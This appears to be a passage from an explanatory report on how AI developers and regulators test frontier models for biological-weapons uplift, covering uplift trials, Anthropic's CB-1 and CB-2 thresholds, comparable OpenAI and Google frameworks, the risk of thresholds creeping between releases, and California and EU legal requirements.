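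Even an attack might not settle the argument, because investigators would have to show that it would have failed without AI. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who could almost have succeeded without it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The case fits the expectation that trained people will come first, but it doesn't show how much Claude helped the scientists or that they intended to build a weapon.

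#### Tests that reassure but never alarm

A common complaint is that these tests are accepted as evidence of safety but not of danger. A developer calls its model safe when it fails an easy test, but when a later model passes, sceptics object that the test was much easier than building a weapon, and somebody writes a harder one. Models could go on passing tests until they were dangerous, without any result being convincing enough to justify expensive precautions.

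Part of this asymmetry is justified, because failing at a necessary step is stronger evidence about the whole project than succeeding at it. But it becomes a problem if developers take no precautions until a test proves the danger. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies had justified releases by pointing to what their models couldn't do. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, predicted that such arguments would fail within a year.

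One remedy is to agree in advance on a test so realistic that passing it would justify costly action. For example, novices, some with access to the model and some without, could get money and several months to complete an entire harmless project, including setting up the laboratory. People would still have to agree on what success rate would be alarming, such as 5% or 50%. They would also need a plan in case both groups do well, because safeguards on the model would then do little to reduce the danger.

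### From test results to safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a similar procedure across large developers. They first name the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. Then they test whether a new model has them. If the model is clearly weaker than one they have already judged safe, that comparison may be enough. Otherwise, they look for a skill that the threat requires and the model can't supply. If they find none, they may simulate a large part of the threat, for instance with an uplift trial. Developers add safeguards to a model that reaches a threshold, and some then assess the remaining risk again.

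In the best-known decision of this kind, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with its ordinary safeguards, had a ratio of 1.70 in the planning trial, compared with about 2.5 for Opus 4. Sonnet 4's ratio was not statistically significant, but with such small groups, the lack of significance is only weak evidence of safety.

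OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* treats the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated extra safeguards, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, and uses early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches them. In one evaluation that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, Google had experts judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about such weapons. This kind of test can show what the models know, but it can't measure uplift without a comparison group.

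#### Anthropic's higher threshold

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1, so the difficult judgements in 2026 have concerned CB-2:

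| Model | Had it reached CB-2? | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | No, but "much less clear" than for earlier models | Without safeguards, it could significantly help well-resourced attackers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | No, "with some uncertainty" | It falls short of replacing rare expert talent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | No | It differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of its weaknesses |
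| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | No | It is good at literature review and computation but judges novelty poorly |

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the safeguards it had applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The company also offers one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. A false alarm therefore does less harm, because legitimate researchers don't have to lose the model altogether.

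The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came partly from an exercise in which teams, including experts, wrote research reports with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

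These figures could support opposite decisions, depending on the threshold. If 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimates imply that Mythos 5.2 made the work about 7.5 times as fast and Opus 5.5 about 4.2 times. Only Mythos 5.2 would have crossed a threshold based on a fivefold gain in speed, and neither model would have crossed one based on feasibility. The time estimates are also opinions, because no group did the work without a model. In METR's first trial, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

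Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but asks how much higher the number would have had to be to show that it had. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden leap in capability. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the previous model, encourages Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

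The threshold itself has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". A model could greatly speed up a competent team without replacing a world-leading specialist, so the same test result might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. There may be good reasons for the change, but outsiders can't easily judge a threshold that has no number and whose wording changes between models.

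### When a trial result expires

Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its assessment of Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An eight-week laboratory trial of Mythos 5.1 that began on 1 September would have ended five weeks after the Opus 5.5 assessment and two weeks before the release of Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues took another six months after their own trial to publish.

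Reassuring results go out of date sooner than worrying ones. A trial that finds no uplift covers only the models tested in it. If one model does give uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, as a reader of SecureBio's essay points out. That presumption can be wrong, however. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 made more critical errors.

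Between trials, developers rely on comparing each new model with an earlier one, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5. This is reasonable for a small change, but small changes add up. Medical statisticians call a similar problem *biocreep*. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the one before, later drugs can be much worse than the first. If evaluators accepted 20% more uplift from each model than from the last, after six releases they would be accepting about three times the original uplift. Comparing every new model with the same reference model would avoid this.

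Once a developer assumes that its models are dangerous without safeguards, another trial showing uplift adds little. The developer more urgently needs to know whether the safeguards work, which requires different tests. Uplift trials remain useful for deciding whether to loosen the safeguards. They are also useful when a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, because users can then remove the safeguards.

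### What the law requires

Anthropic says its testing has to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The company also has external evaluators test its models as part of its compliance framework.

The California law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they assess whether a model has reached them. The risks the law covers include expert-level help with making a biological weapon. When developers release a new model, they must summarize their assessments and disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing,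 and to reduce serious risks.

Neither law prescribes a proxy task, a number of participants or a maximum uplift, so developers largely set the standard they must meet. California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their thresholds vague.

Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit thresholds, such as an uplift ratio that triggers a mandatory review. But a legal limit on the ratio alone would be easy to evade, since a developer could pick a task that many people can finish without help, which would keep the ratio low. Regulators would also have to specify the task, or at least the share of people who should succeed at it without a model. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose that government AI institutes register trial plans before the data come in, using a secure process that keeps sensitive details private.
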